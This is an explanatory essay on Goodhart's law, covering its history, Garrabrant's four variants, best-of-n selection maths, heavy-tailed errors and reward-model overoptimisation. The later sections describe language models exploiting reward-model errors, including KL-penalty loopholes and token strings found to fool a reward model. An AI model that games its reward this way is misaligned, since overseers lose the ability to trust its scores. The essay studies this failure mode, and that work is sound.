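# Does Goodhart's law hold for every kind of learning system?

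## Goodhart's law and the four ways a proxy can fail

Goodhart's law is the adage that when people try to raise a number that stands in for something they care about, the number tends to stop tracking that thing. For example, a university that wants good scientists can't measure scientific merit directly, so it counts citations, and a school that wants educated children looks at exam grades. Such numbers usually track the goal at first. The idea began in monetary policy. It now comes up constantly in machine learning, where training a system means raising a score, and the score nearly always stands in for something nobody knows how to write down.

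### The 1975 wording and the popular one

In the early 1970s many central banks set targets for the money supply to help control inflation. Each country picked the monetary aggregate (a way of counting the money in circulation) that had kept the steadiest relationship with incomes and prices. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart, who spent many years at the Bank of England, recalls in his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the oil shock and other upheavals could account for some of this. But he was struck that the breakdowns looked worst for the aggregates that countries had chosen as targets.

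Goodhart stated his law at a conference in Sydney in July 1975: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The Reserve Bank of Australia lists his conference paper, on British monetary management, as the first reference to the law. Goodhart meant the line as a throwaway, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, but he has kept the wording. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) applies it to prediction models whose subjects manipulate the data about themselves.

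Most people know the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She adapted it from a formulation of Keith Hoskin's in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about audit in British universities.

Goodhart was talking about a relationship between two quantities, with money on one side and incomes and prices on the other, whereas Strathern's sentence is about a single measure, and some measures don't stand in for anything. Dan Davies's *goodhart as epistemologist* gives the example of a thermostat, which measures and targets the temperature without making the reading any worse. Someone trying to wipe out smallpox does well to count smallpox cases. Goodhart was not against targets either. He advised on the 1989 New Zealand law that began modern inflation targeting, as Davies points out in *trying to do something you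 probably shouldn't*. On Davies's reading, the law applies only to stand-ins, so it doesn't cover people who target the very thing they care about, though they may still face bad data.

A reader of the second essay replied that almost nothing can be measured that directly. Officials count detected or reported smallpox cases, and they can lower that number by testing less. Davies's distinction still holds, but few measures fall on the safe side of it.

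Taken literally, the 1975 wording is false. Noah Smith (2013), in *Two versions of Goodhart's Law*, offers hand-washing as a counterexample. Places where people washed their hands more had less communicable disease; governments then made food workers wash their hands, and the correlation held. One commenter pointed out that hand-washing causes the drop in disease, whereas people buy more ice cream because the weather is hot, so outlawing ice cream won't change the weather. Another commenter said that with large enough rewards and penalties, people would misport their hand-washing. Smith answered that they already do, but that the lying is small compared with the real compliance. The commenter replied that this wouldn't last if billions depended on the reports. That seems right, and it means that whether the law holds depends partly on how strong the incentives are.

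In these sentences, Goodhart claimed that a relationship collapses, and Strathern claimed that a measure gets worse at measuring. Neither claim establishes whether people are harmed by ending up with less of what they wanted.

### Four variants

In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, proposed that Goodhart's law covers at least four different mechanisms. In each, the designer has a goal, G, that they can't measure or optimise directly, so they optimise a measurable proxy, M, instead. The error is the difference M − G. In Garrabrant's examples, the goal is usually basketball ability and the proxy is height.

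In regressional Goodhart, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's error. Height helps in basketball, but a scout who picks a random seven-footer has selected partly for height that brought no skill with it. The player Garrabrant rated the best was only 6'3". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, model the error as bell-shaped noise. A candidate with a very high proxy score then probably has both a high true value and a lucky draw of noise, so the true value will predictably fall short of the score. They argue that every inexact proxy has this problem. Regressional Goodhart is the mildest of the four failures because the highest scorer is still the best bet when nothing else is wrong, and some critics deny that it is Goodhart's law at all.

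Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation reaches cases unlike those in which people found the proxy to track the goal. Selecting for the greatest height on record, for example, would pick Robert Wadlow, who reached 8'11" because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant split this variant in two. In the first kind, the model behind the proxy is too simple. An analyst might fit a straight line or a gentle curve to data from a narrow range, where more complicated terms hardly matter, and selection then moves to a range where they do. In the second kind, the regime changes. The world or the instrument works differently outside the observed range, so even a perfect account of that range fails beyond it. An anemometer, for instance, may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. More careful modelling of the familiar cases could in principle fix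 the first problem but not the second.

Causal Goodhart occurs when acting to raise the proxy breaks or bypasses the link between the proxy and the goal. In Garrabrant's example, height is now the goal and basketball ability is the proxy. Someone who wants to be taller notices that tall people are good at basketball, and takes up basketball. A reader suggested an example that keeps height as the proxy, in which a college team puts its players in high heels, so they measure taller but play worse.

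Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places where the intervention can land:

- It can land on a shared cause of proxy and goal. If a teacher drills general test-taking skill, scores on two correlated tests may both go up, but one of the things that made them move together is now fixed, and each becomes a poorer guide to the other. The pupils needn't be any worse off.
- It can land on an intermediary, a step in the chain that leads from goal to proxy. Learning produces correct answers and correct answers produce marks, so a teacher who dictates the answers raises the marks and leaves the learning where it was.
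- It can land on the metric itself, as when the teacher simply changes the grades.

These failures don't require ignorance. A planner who understands wind perfectly will still change the wind speeds that made a site attractive if they build enough windmills there. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi have since proposed another way to divide the causal structures into three types: the ordinary shared cause, a new arrangement they call "mirror confounding", and a cascade.

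In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with other aims exploits the fact that the proxy is in use, as when aspiring basketball players lie about their height. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish misaligned agents from cobra effects. A misaligned agent already has its own goal, knows which metric the regulator (their word for whoever chooses the metric) will select on, and acts so that the selection serves that goal. They link this case to Campbell's law, an older social-science adage about the corruption of indicators. In a cobra effect, the regulator creates the incentive. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, about colonial India, where the British paid a bounty for dead cobras and people started breeding them, which the officials hadn't considered. In a milder version of the cobra effect, the agent doesn't change what causes the metric but only selects hard on it, which worsens regressional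 or extremal failures.

The four variants arise under different conditions. A regulator can run into regressional and extremal failure just by discarding every case below some cut-off. Causal failure requires an intervention, and Garrabrant gives a test for it: look at cases where the proxy happens to be high, instead of making it high, and the problem goes away. Adversarial failure requires a second agent, but that agent breaks the proxy through the other three kinds of failure, so calling a failure "adversarial" identifies who caused it but not how.

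### How bad is it?

People use "Goodhart's law" to describe at least four outcomes: the proxy overstates the goal, the correlation between them weakens, the goal stops rising, or the goal falls. These outcomes are easy to confuse, and a small calculation shows why confusing them is a mistake.

Suppose goal and error are independent and bell-shaped, each with an average of zero, and that the goal has a variance of 3 and the error a variance of 1. Across the whole population, proxy and goal correlate at 0.87. If we keep only the candidates who score above 8 on the proxy, about one in 32,000, they average roughly 8.5 on the proxy and 6.3 on the goal, so the proxy overstates the goal. The correlation among them falls to about 0.35, because their proxy scores are bunched together and most of the remaining variation in the goal is unrelated to those scores. Both symptoms are present, yet selection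 has raised the average goal value from 0 to 6.3, and a stricter cut-off would raise it further.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives an example of a goal that stops rising. The goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error follows an exponential distribution, in which each further step up is rarer than the last by a constant factor. Once the cut-off passes 1, raising it further removes good and mediocre candidates in the same proportion, so the average goal among the survivors stays constant while the proxy keeps climbing.

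The remaining outcome is damage to the goal. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy keeps rising while the goal falls. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) construct a case in which the error tends to be largest where the goal is smallest, so selecting for the very highest proxy scores means selecting for bad candidates. They also sort the possible outcomes into four grades, according to what happens as the cut-off on the proxy rises without limit.

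| Grade | Correlation among top scorers | Average goal among top scorers |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | stays positive | approaches its maximum |
| Benign | shrinks to zero | approaches its maximum |
| Weak | not part of the definition | stays below some ceiling short of its maximum |
| Strong | not part of the definition | approaches its minimum |

The bell-curve example above is benign. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the same is true of bell-shaped goals and errors generally, including correlated ones, provided that the goal varies more than the error. The average goal grows in proportion to the cut-off, and the correlation shrinks in inverse proportion to it.

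El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "weak" and "strong" a year earlier for a correlation among top scorers that is near zero or negative, whereas the newer definitions depend on the goal's final value. Under the newer definitions, a goal that rises and then falls back to the population average counts as weak because it never nears its minimum, even though further optimisation has erased all the gains. These definitions also assume that optimisation continues without end. Real systems stop at some point, and a "strong" case may look excellent when its designers stop.

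### The same problem in machine learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Nobody can write a reward formula for something like a helpful answer, so developers often use a reward model, which is trained on human comparisons of outputs to score another model's outputs. A grader is anything that assigns the score, whether a person, a test or a model.

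Best-of-n involves no retraining. It means drawing n outputs from a model and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

Optimisation strength is how far a process pushes the proxy above what an unoptimised system would score. Researchers often track it with KL divergence, which measures how far optimisation has moved the distribution of outputs from the original. It is the average, over the optimised system's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become. The divergence is zero when the distribution has not changed, about 0.7 (the logarithm of 2) when the system is restricted to the top half of its outputs, and about 4.6 when it is restricted to the top hundredth.

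Best-of-n is purely selection, since every candidate comes from the original model. Reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that the original model would almost never have shown, and a system that acts in an environment may change the things that produce its score. Going by the definitions, regressional failure should need only selection and an imperfect proxy. Extremal failure should also need enough optimization to reach cases unlike the familiar ones, causal failure a way of searching that can act on the world, and adversarial failure something that models the evaluator. These categories may overlap in learning systems, however. A model in training is the designer's tool for raising the proxy, but if it comes to represent what its grader rewards, it also starts to resemble the second agent in adversarial failure.

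## Picking the highest-scoring candidate from noisy measurements

The simplest optimiser is best-of-n, which keeps the top scorer out of n candidates. It doesn't alter the candidates or act on the world, and nobody involved knows how the scoring works, so any failure must come from selection on an imperfect proxy.

### The regression formula

Suppose that goal and proxy are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and so does every weighted sum of the two. To keep the algebra short, measure both as distances from their averages. Now write the goal as a multiple of the score plus a remainder:

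G = bM + R

Choose b so that the remainder has no covariance with the score. (Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and a quantity's variance is its covariance with itself.) That requires Cov(G, M) − b × Var(M) = 0, so

b = Cov(G, M) / Var(M)

For jointly normal quantities, zero covariance implies independence, so a candidate's score carries no information about R. Since R averages zero, a candidate with score m has an expected goal value of b × m.

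If goal and error are independent, the slope b becomes Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)). It was 3/4 in the earlier bell-curve example, which is why candidates averaging 8.5 on the proxy averaged 6.3 on the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) interprets the formula to mean that optimisation is split between the goal and the noise in proportion to their variances. The paper also proves that the formula holds approximately for errors that are not normal but stay within a narrow band.

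If the goal and the error are independent and each has a variance of 1, the slope is 1/2 and the scores have a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.41. The expected top score is 1.41 times the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve. There is no simple formula for that maximum, but *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an exact integral for it, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, by the essayist Gwern, tabulates it as 2.51 for n = 100. On average, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates therefore scores about 3.55 and has a true value of about 1.77, compared with 2.51 if the measurement were perfect.

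| Candidates drawn | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Best true value in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The winner's goal value rises in every row, but slowly, because the expected maximum grows no faster than the square root of 2 ln n. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 adds only about 0.52. On average, the winner is worth 71% of the best candidate available. That percentage is the correlation between proxy and goal, and for jointly normal variables it is the same for any n.

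### Shortfall and overstatement

The highest-scoring of 100 candidates has a true value 0.73 below that of the best candidate in the batch (the shortfall) and 1.77 below its own score (the overstatement). With 1,000 candidates, the shortfall grows to 0.95 and the overstatement to 2.29.

The measurement errors average zero over the whole batch, but the highest-scoring candidate's error is usually positive, so its score overstates its true value. Demski and Garrabrant make the general point in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that an unbiased estimate stops being unbiased once we select the highest-scoring candidate. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse.

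In the worked example, halving every score would remove the overstatement, because the winner's average score and average true value would both be 1.77. But the same candidate would still win, and would still be 0.73 worse than the best one. Reducing that shortfall takes a better measurement. Overstatement therefore matters much less to someone who only has to choose a candidate than to someone who has to plan around the winner's value.

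On AI leaderboards, the gain from picking the highest score can be almost entirely overstatement. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard. To measure the benefit, they entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them.

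Picking the better-scoring copy does the company no harm, because the copies are equally good. The goal doesn't vary between them, so the slope is zero and the whole difference in score is error. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, and some of that gap may reflect real quality. Picking the higher scorer is ordinary regressional Goodhart for the company, but it is also adversarial for people who read the leaderboard, because the company chooses what to publish knowing that they rely on the score.

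### Why the tails come apart

The shortfall is closely related to a pattern that Gregory Lewis described in *Why the tails come apart* (2014). People who are the most extreme on a predictor are seldom the most extreme on the thing it predicts. For instance, the fastest servers in tennis are good players, but they aren't the very best. Lewis argues that this pattern would appear even without a hidden trade-off, such as players neglecting the rest of their game to work on their serve.

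A scatter plot of two correlated quantities roughly fills an ellipse, and the rightmost point of a tilted ellipse is not its highest point. Lewis explains this with a toy model in which wealth depends equally on two independent traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. If ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, around 500 are three above. The ten are richer on average, but probably none of them is also two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness. Several of the 500 will be, and they end up richer than a typical member of the ten.

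The gap widens in proportion to the score. With a correlation of 0.5, people four standard deviations up on the predictor average only two up on the outcome. (Lewis calls this an R-square of 0.5, but the numbers fit a correlation of 0.5, which accounts for a quarter of the variance, not half.)

The top scorer is the best candidate less often than one might guess. In Gwern's simulations, a 50% chance of picking the best of 100 candidates requires a correlation of about 0.91. At the worked example's correlation of 0.71, the chance is already down to about 50% with six candidates. For any correlation short of perfect, the chance keeps falling towards zero as the batch grows.

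A mismatch between the highest-scoring candidate and the best one is a poor reason to distrust a measure. Even if scores and true values had a correlation of 0.9999, the candidate with the highest score in a large enough batch would usually not be the one with the highest true value. The top scorer's average true value would still rise as the batch grew. We can therefore learn very little about how useful height is in basketball from the fact that the best player isn't the tallest.

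### How much of this is unavoidable?

Manheim and Garrabrant write that regressional Goodhart "cannot be avoided", whichever measure the regulator picks. Shortfall and overstatement always appear in their model, where the error is independent normal noise, but this isn't true for all proxies.

One part of Goodhart's law holds for every kind of learning system. Choosing from a batch by an imperfect ranking can do no better than choosing by the goal itself, because the top scorer can't be better than the best candidate in the batch.

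Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, prove that if the share of candidates selected stays fixed, scaling down the measurement error never reduces the share of selected candidates who are above any given quality standard. This holds for any kind of error, including error that depends on the true value. They show that there is a true value at which the effect of noise changes direction: reducing the noise lowers the chances of candidates below it and raises the chances of candidates above it. Since the number of places is fixed, places pass from worse candidates to better ones.

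More noise can raise the average quality of the candidates who pass if the selector accepts everyone above a fixed cut-off, which is how Manheim and Garrabrant model selection. With independent normal variables, this happens when a noise-free test would pass more than about 80% of candidates. Adding some noise then removes more candidates than it lets in, and the average among those left goes up. The selector still makes worse decisions. Lu and Smits show that if each mistake counts in proportion to the candidate's distance from the cut-off, the total loss never falls as the noise grows. Best-of-n always selects exactly one candidate, so it resembles accepting a fixed share of candidates.

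Overstatement is not general. The winner's expected error has the same sign as Var(error) + Cov(G, error), so a sufficiently negative covariance makes the score too low. Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that the slope can then exceed 1. Suppose the goal has a variance of 4, the error has a variance of 1, and their covariance is −1.5. Then:

- Cov(G, M) = 4 − 1.5 = 2.5
- Var(M) = 4 + 1 − 3 = 2
- b = 2.5 / 2 = 1.25

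The highest-scoring of 100 candidates again scores 3.55 on average, but its true value averages 4.43. A cautious examiner could produce these numbers by giving only 0.625 marks for each extra point of merit, plus some noise. Picking the highest mark then tends to select a candidate the examiner underrated. That candidate still falls an average of 0.58 short of the best in the batch, whose true value averages 5.02.

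If the two variances are swapped, so that the goal has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 4, the slope becomes −0.25 and the winner is worse on average than a random pick. The proxy is then negatively correlated with the goal across the whole population, so anyone who checked would reject it. For jointly normal variables, a positive correlation at the start guarantees that the expected value of the goal keeps rising with the score.

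Even the shortfall disappears if the proxy ranks candidates exactly as the goal does, even if its errors are enormous. For example, the hottest city is the same in Fahrenheit as in Celsius, although nearly every number is different. Cubing the goal also leaves the winner unchanged.

A proxy that ranks outcomes correctly can still favor the wrong option when the outcomes are uncertain. For example, the cube of a goal ranks outcomes in the same order as the goal itself. But a certain value of 2 has a higher average goal than a coin flip between 0 and 3 (2 against 1.5), while the coin flip has the higher average cube (13.5 against 8). Learning systems often face such choices because they select policies (rules for acting) whose results vary. As Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) explain in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that, trivial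 cases aside, a proxy reward is safe from this kind of failure only if it ranks the policies in the same order as the true reward.

### Does it count as Goodhart's law?

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an essay from December 2019, argues that regressional Goodhart is only imperfect measurement. If taller players are better on average all the way up, height was a decent but imperfect measure before anyone selected on it, and it is no worse among the tallest. This fits neither Strathern's wording, since the measure hasn't stopped being good, nor Goodhart's, since the regularity hasn't collapsed. The essay concedes that the correlation is usually weaker within a narrow range of scores, but calls it doubtful that Garrabrant meant this.

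One remedy would be to drop regressional Goodhart from the taxonomy. Another would be to broaden the law to cover any frequent failure to optimise a goal through an imperfect proxy. The essay favours a narrower definition that covers only failures beyond the error anyone should expect from an imperfect correlation. It allows that the divergence of the tails is arguably unintuitive, so regressional Goodhart might belong in the taxonomy as a name for losses larger than people naively expect.

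Manheim replied that he had already conceded or addressed much of this in his existing work. He said his paper with Garrabrant had made the connection to diverging tails clearer, and that his later posts on selection and control might help separate regressional from extremal failure. He didn't directly respond to the criticism that regressional Goodhart is just imperfect measurement.

The objection is right when the score is used only to choose a candidate. In the worked example, each extra point of score predicts half a point more of the goal at every level, and selection doesn't change that. The objection is less convincing when the score is also used to estimate how good the chosen candidate is. Scores are correct on average across the batch, but the winner's is 1.77 too high, so someone who takes scores at face value could fairly say that the measure has got worse.

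The effect is useful as a baseline. Gao and colleagues reasoned in 2022 that if it were the only problem with their reward models, the goal would always rise with the proxy. They saw the goal fall, so either the noise violated their assumptions or another variant of Goodhart's law was involved.

### Where the candidates come from

The derivation makes no assumption about where the candidates came from. They could be job applicants, random designs or outputs from a language model. If selection is based only on the score, a winner's expected value depends on its score and on how goal and error vary together among the candidates.

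Aouad and colleagues found that this simple picture fits language models rather well. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for the true goal, trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, and then optimised against the smaller ones using either best-of-n or tilting, which shifts a model's probabilities towards higher-scoring outputs. With both methods, the gains resembled those from choosing among independent normal draws with noisy feedback, and the researchers' formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

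Their theory also shows that the worked example assumes a fresh measurement for every new candidate. A reward model instead learns from a fixed set of comparisons, which in their theory contain no information about responses that never appear in them. The possible gain in the goal therefore has a ceiling, which grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 40%. Once the gain reaches the ceiling, drawing more candidates can't be relied on to increase it.

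The search must also leave the joint distribution of goal and error unchanged. Suppose job applicants start practising for a test, which raises the variance of the error from 1 to 3 but doesn't affect their ability. The slope falls from 1/2 to 1/4, so the expected ability of an applicant who scores 3.55 falls from 1.77 to 0.89. A search that builds new candidates from earlier high scorers can have the same effect if error is easier to increase than the goal. If the error is heavy-tailed, the expected goal is no longer a linear function of the score, even when the search only selects among existing candidates.

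## The same selection when errors can be extreme

In the bell-curve examples with independent errors, a larger batch always helped a little because enormous errors almost never occur. Now suppose an instrument scores 999 candidates in 1,000 exactly right but adds 100 points to the remaining one, regardless of that candidate's true value. True values still follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the selector still keeps the highest scorer.

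| Candidates drawn | Chance of no glitch in the batch | Winner's true value | Winner's true value with bell-shaped error of equal variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 2.27 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1.37 | 0.98 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 1.50 | 1.16 |

If no candidate in the batch has a glitch, the best one wins. If exactly one has a glitch, that candidate wins, because no real difference in ability can make up 100 points. Its true value is 0 on average. The winner's expected true value therefore peaks at about 2.3 near n = 150, then falls as glitch-free batches become rare.

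It recovers because every glitch adds the same 100 points. A batch of 10,000 contains about ten glitched items, and the best of those wins, so picking from 10,000 is roughly as good as picking from ten with a perfect instrument.

Proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.30 across the whole population. If they were jointly normal, that correlation would keep the expected goal rising as n grows, but here it falls. Bell-shaped errors with the same variance give a worse result at n = 100 but never cause a decline, so the size of the errors doesn't explain the fall. The failure, which happens without anyone intervening or gaming the score, is regressional, since the selector picks a candidate because of its error. It is also extremal, because large batches include a kind of candidate that a check of a few dozen would probably miss.

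If glitches had no maximum size, the recovery might never happen. Larger batches would contain larger glitches, and the candidate with the largest glitch would win.

### Light and heavy tails

A quantity X is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Formally, e^(tx) × P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every t > 0. Power laws and log-normal distributions are heavy-tailed. Bell curves and the exponential distribution are light-tailed, though the exponential is a borderline case. The 100-point glitch is technically light-tailed because it has a maximum.

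Suppose a candidate scored 20, and we want to know whether their true value is more likely to be 0 or 2. A true value of 0 requires an error of 20, while a true value of 2 requires an error of 18.

- If errors follow a standard bell curve, an error of 18 is about 10^16 times likelier than one of 20, so the score is strong evidence for the higher value.
- If errors are exponential with an average of 1, it is 7.4 times likelier. The ratio would be the same for a score of 200.
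- If the density of errors falls as the fourth power of their size, it is only 1.5 times likelier. At a score of 200 the ratio is down to 1.04, and the score reveals almost nothing about the candidate.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyzed several such cases in 2024, assuming that error and goal are independent. When the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, the average goal among top scorers first rises and then drops back to the population average as the cut-off rises. Along the way, the correlation between score and goal among top scorers turns negative. A candidate with a low true value needs a larger error to pass the cut-off, and the average overshoot of a power-law error grows in proportion to the error needed, so the worse candidates who pass tend to pass by more. If the goal also follows a power law, whichever has the heavier tail dominates the top scores.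 When the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation among top scorers approaches 1.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for best-of-n when the goal is bounded and the error is independent. As n grows, the winner's expected goal approaches its maximum under bell-shaped errors, levels off somewhere above the average under exponential-type errors, and returns to the average under heavy-tailed errors. The theorem also settles a puzzle left open by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, whose numerical runs with log-normal error showed the goal falling and then climbing to a new high. They advised readers to treat this result cautiously, and the theorem shows that any such climb must be temporary.

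The gains from selection can vanish very slowly. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, the heaviest-tailed errors produced a clear decline within 512 draws. With a milder heavy-tailed error, the winner was still improving at 512 draws, although the theorem implies that the gains eventually vanish.

### Penalising a model for drifting

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original model, hoping that the reward model is accurate on outputs like the original's. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this protection can fail. If the rewards for the original model's outputs are heavy-tailed, then for any average reward, however high, and any limit on the KL divergence, however small, there is a model that reaches that reward within that limit.

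Their proof builds one. Choose a high threshold t and make outputs that score above it appear with probability c/t. These outputs contribute at least c to the average reward. The KL cost is about

(c/t) × ln[(c/t) / P(reward > t)]

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence approaches zero as the threshold rises. Suppose that rewards above t have a probability of 1/t³, c is 10 and t is a million. Outputs that used to appear once in 10^18 draws now appear once in 100,000. The average reward rises by at least 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003. With an exponential tail, the same method would produce a KL divergence of nearly 10.

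Almost everything this model writes is what the original would have written. Kwa and colleagues also show that if the goal is light-tailed, the change in its average approaches zero as the KL divergence does. The proxy can therefore grow without limit while the goal's average stays where it started, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a forum post on the same mathematics, compares the term to "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network completely loses a skill. "Catastrophic" here means that optimisation ends up achieving nothing, which would count only as weak Goodhart under Majka and El-Mhamdi's definitions.

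The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training would produce them. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence, which might still improve performance on the goal. They are more worried about a fixed cap on the divergence. Once a model reaches the cap, making its rare exploits more extreme can raise its reward more than writing better answers would.

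Light-tailed errors lead to the opposite result, provided that they are independent of the goal and the goal has no upper limit. As the penalty's weight β shrinks towards zero, the expected goal of the best policy goes to infinity. That policy multiplies each output's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(score/β). Since the score is goal plus error, the factor splits into e^(goal/β) × e^(error/β), and with independence the second part doesn't affect the distribution of the goal. The goal then rises as if the proxy were perfect. (Exponential errors are an awkward borderline case, because no best policy exists once the penalty is weak enough.)

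Kwa and colleagues also studied plain selection, in which everything above a cut-off survives, to see whether the result was specific to KL divergence. If the error is independent of the goal, slightly more regular than the definition of heavy tails requires, and sufficiently heavier-tailed than the goal, then the average goal value among survivors returns to the population average as the cut-off rises. The proof divides the possible goal values into four ranges. Within the ordinary range, the error's tail is so flat that a somewhat higher goal value hardly changes a candidate's chance of passing, so selection barely changes the distribution of goal values there. The other three ranges are too improbable among survivors to affect the average.

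If the error's tail is instead lighter than every exponential, the average goal value among survivors grows without limit. Each further unit of error becomes so much rarer than the last that a very high score has to come partly from the goal.

### When the error depends on the goal

Unlike the result that a heavy-tailed reward can defeat the KL penalty, the reassuring results assume independence. Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate this assumption, and that the obvious ways of weakening it make the theorems false.

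Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the goal follows a standard bell curve. The error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 for candidates whose goal lies between −1 and 1, and is zero for everyone else. The proxy is unbiased at every level of the goal, and no tail is heavy. Yet nearly all the highest scores belong to mediocre candidates with large errors, because those errors are spread more widely than the goal itself. Kwa and colleagues say the expected goal approaches 0 as the score rises. The limit should be 1, because a higher goal still makes an extreme score more likely among the mediocre candidates, but either way the expected goal stops improving.

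In these models, independent errors can at worst bring the expected goal back to average, but it can fall below average when the errors depend on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an error that has zero mean and the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a heavier tail where the goal is worse. Harder selection then favours the worst candidates, and the expected goal falls without limit.

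Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the independence assumption in 2025 and studied two cases. In the first, benign case, the goal and error are jointly normal, and the correlation among top scorers vanishes while the average goal keeps rising. Their formulas show that this correlation is a poor guide to the damage. If the goal has a variance of 3, the error has a variance of 1, and their covariance rises from 0 to 1, the correlation at a given high cut-off doubles, but the goal gained per point of score falls from 0.75 to 0.67.

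The second is their "strong" case, with an exponential goal that averages 1 and a power-law error that tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. Surprisingly, as the cut-off rises, the survivors' average goal falls towards its minimum of zero faster when the error's tail is lighter. If the smallest possible error is 1 and the cut-off is 100, that average is about 1/10,000 when the error's density falls as the third power of the error's size, and about 1/100,000,000 when it falls as the fifth.

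This comparison is a little misleading because it holds the score fixed. A score above 100 is much rarer under the lighter tail, so reaching it takes much harder selection. In their model, the average goal among survivors is roughly equal to the fraction of candidates who survive, so keeping the top one in a million gives an average goal of about one in a million under either tail. The link between large errors and bad candidates ruins the goal, and a lighter tail doesn't remove that link.

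Gui and colleagues show that best-of-n can do worse than a random pick even when errors are bell-shaped, if the errors are most spread out among the worst candidates. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe the same effect for questions with right and wrong answers. When right answers score higher on average but wrong answers have more variable scores, the difference in averages decides the winner in a small batch. As the batch grows, the difference in spread takes over, until the top score almost always belongs to a wrong answer.

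### Tails measured in reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. The Pythia model scored 30,000 strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and its scores looked roughly bell-shaped. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model also looked roughly bell-shaped, but the shape of its scores for random tokens was ambiguous.

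Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the researchers also searched for token strings that Starling would score highly. The best string they found was so unlikely under the Llama model that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise average reward by less than 0.03. Selecting ordinary outputs by score raises reward far more at the same divergence. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings. It also examined the tail of the reward rather than the error, and a light-tailed reward makes heavy-tailed error unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

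If errors in reward models were light-tailed and independent, overoptimisation shouldn't happen, yet Gao and colleagues had observed it in 2022. Kwa and colleagues think dependence is the most likely explanation. Later evidence fits this. Gui and colleagues tested 65 pairings of a reward model with a task, using 32 answers per prompt. In six pairings, all involving writing code, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than the average answer. One of the six used a Starling 7B reward model, from the same family as the one with the bell-shaped scores. Picking the program it scored highest out of 32 gave a correct program about 16 percentage points less often than picking one at random.

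In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to attack a newer reward model by finding token strings that fool it. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than a bell curve's. That is a weaker property than being heavy-tailed, and it describes the attacker's outputs, whereas the theorem about KL penalties concerns the outputs of the original model.

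### Does best-of-n escape?

Zhang and colleagues prove that best-of-n avoids the severe form of the problem for rewards with "sub-Weibull" tails, where the chance of a reward larger than t is at most about e^(−(t/K)^θ). K sets the scale, and a smaller θ allows a heavier tail, so the result includes some heavy-tailed rewards with θ below 1. They show that the winner's average reward grows no faster than (ln n)^(1/θ), so it can't explode as it can under a KL penalty.

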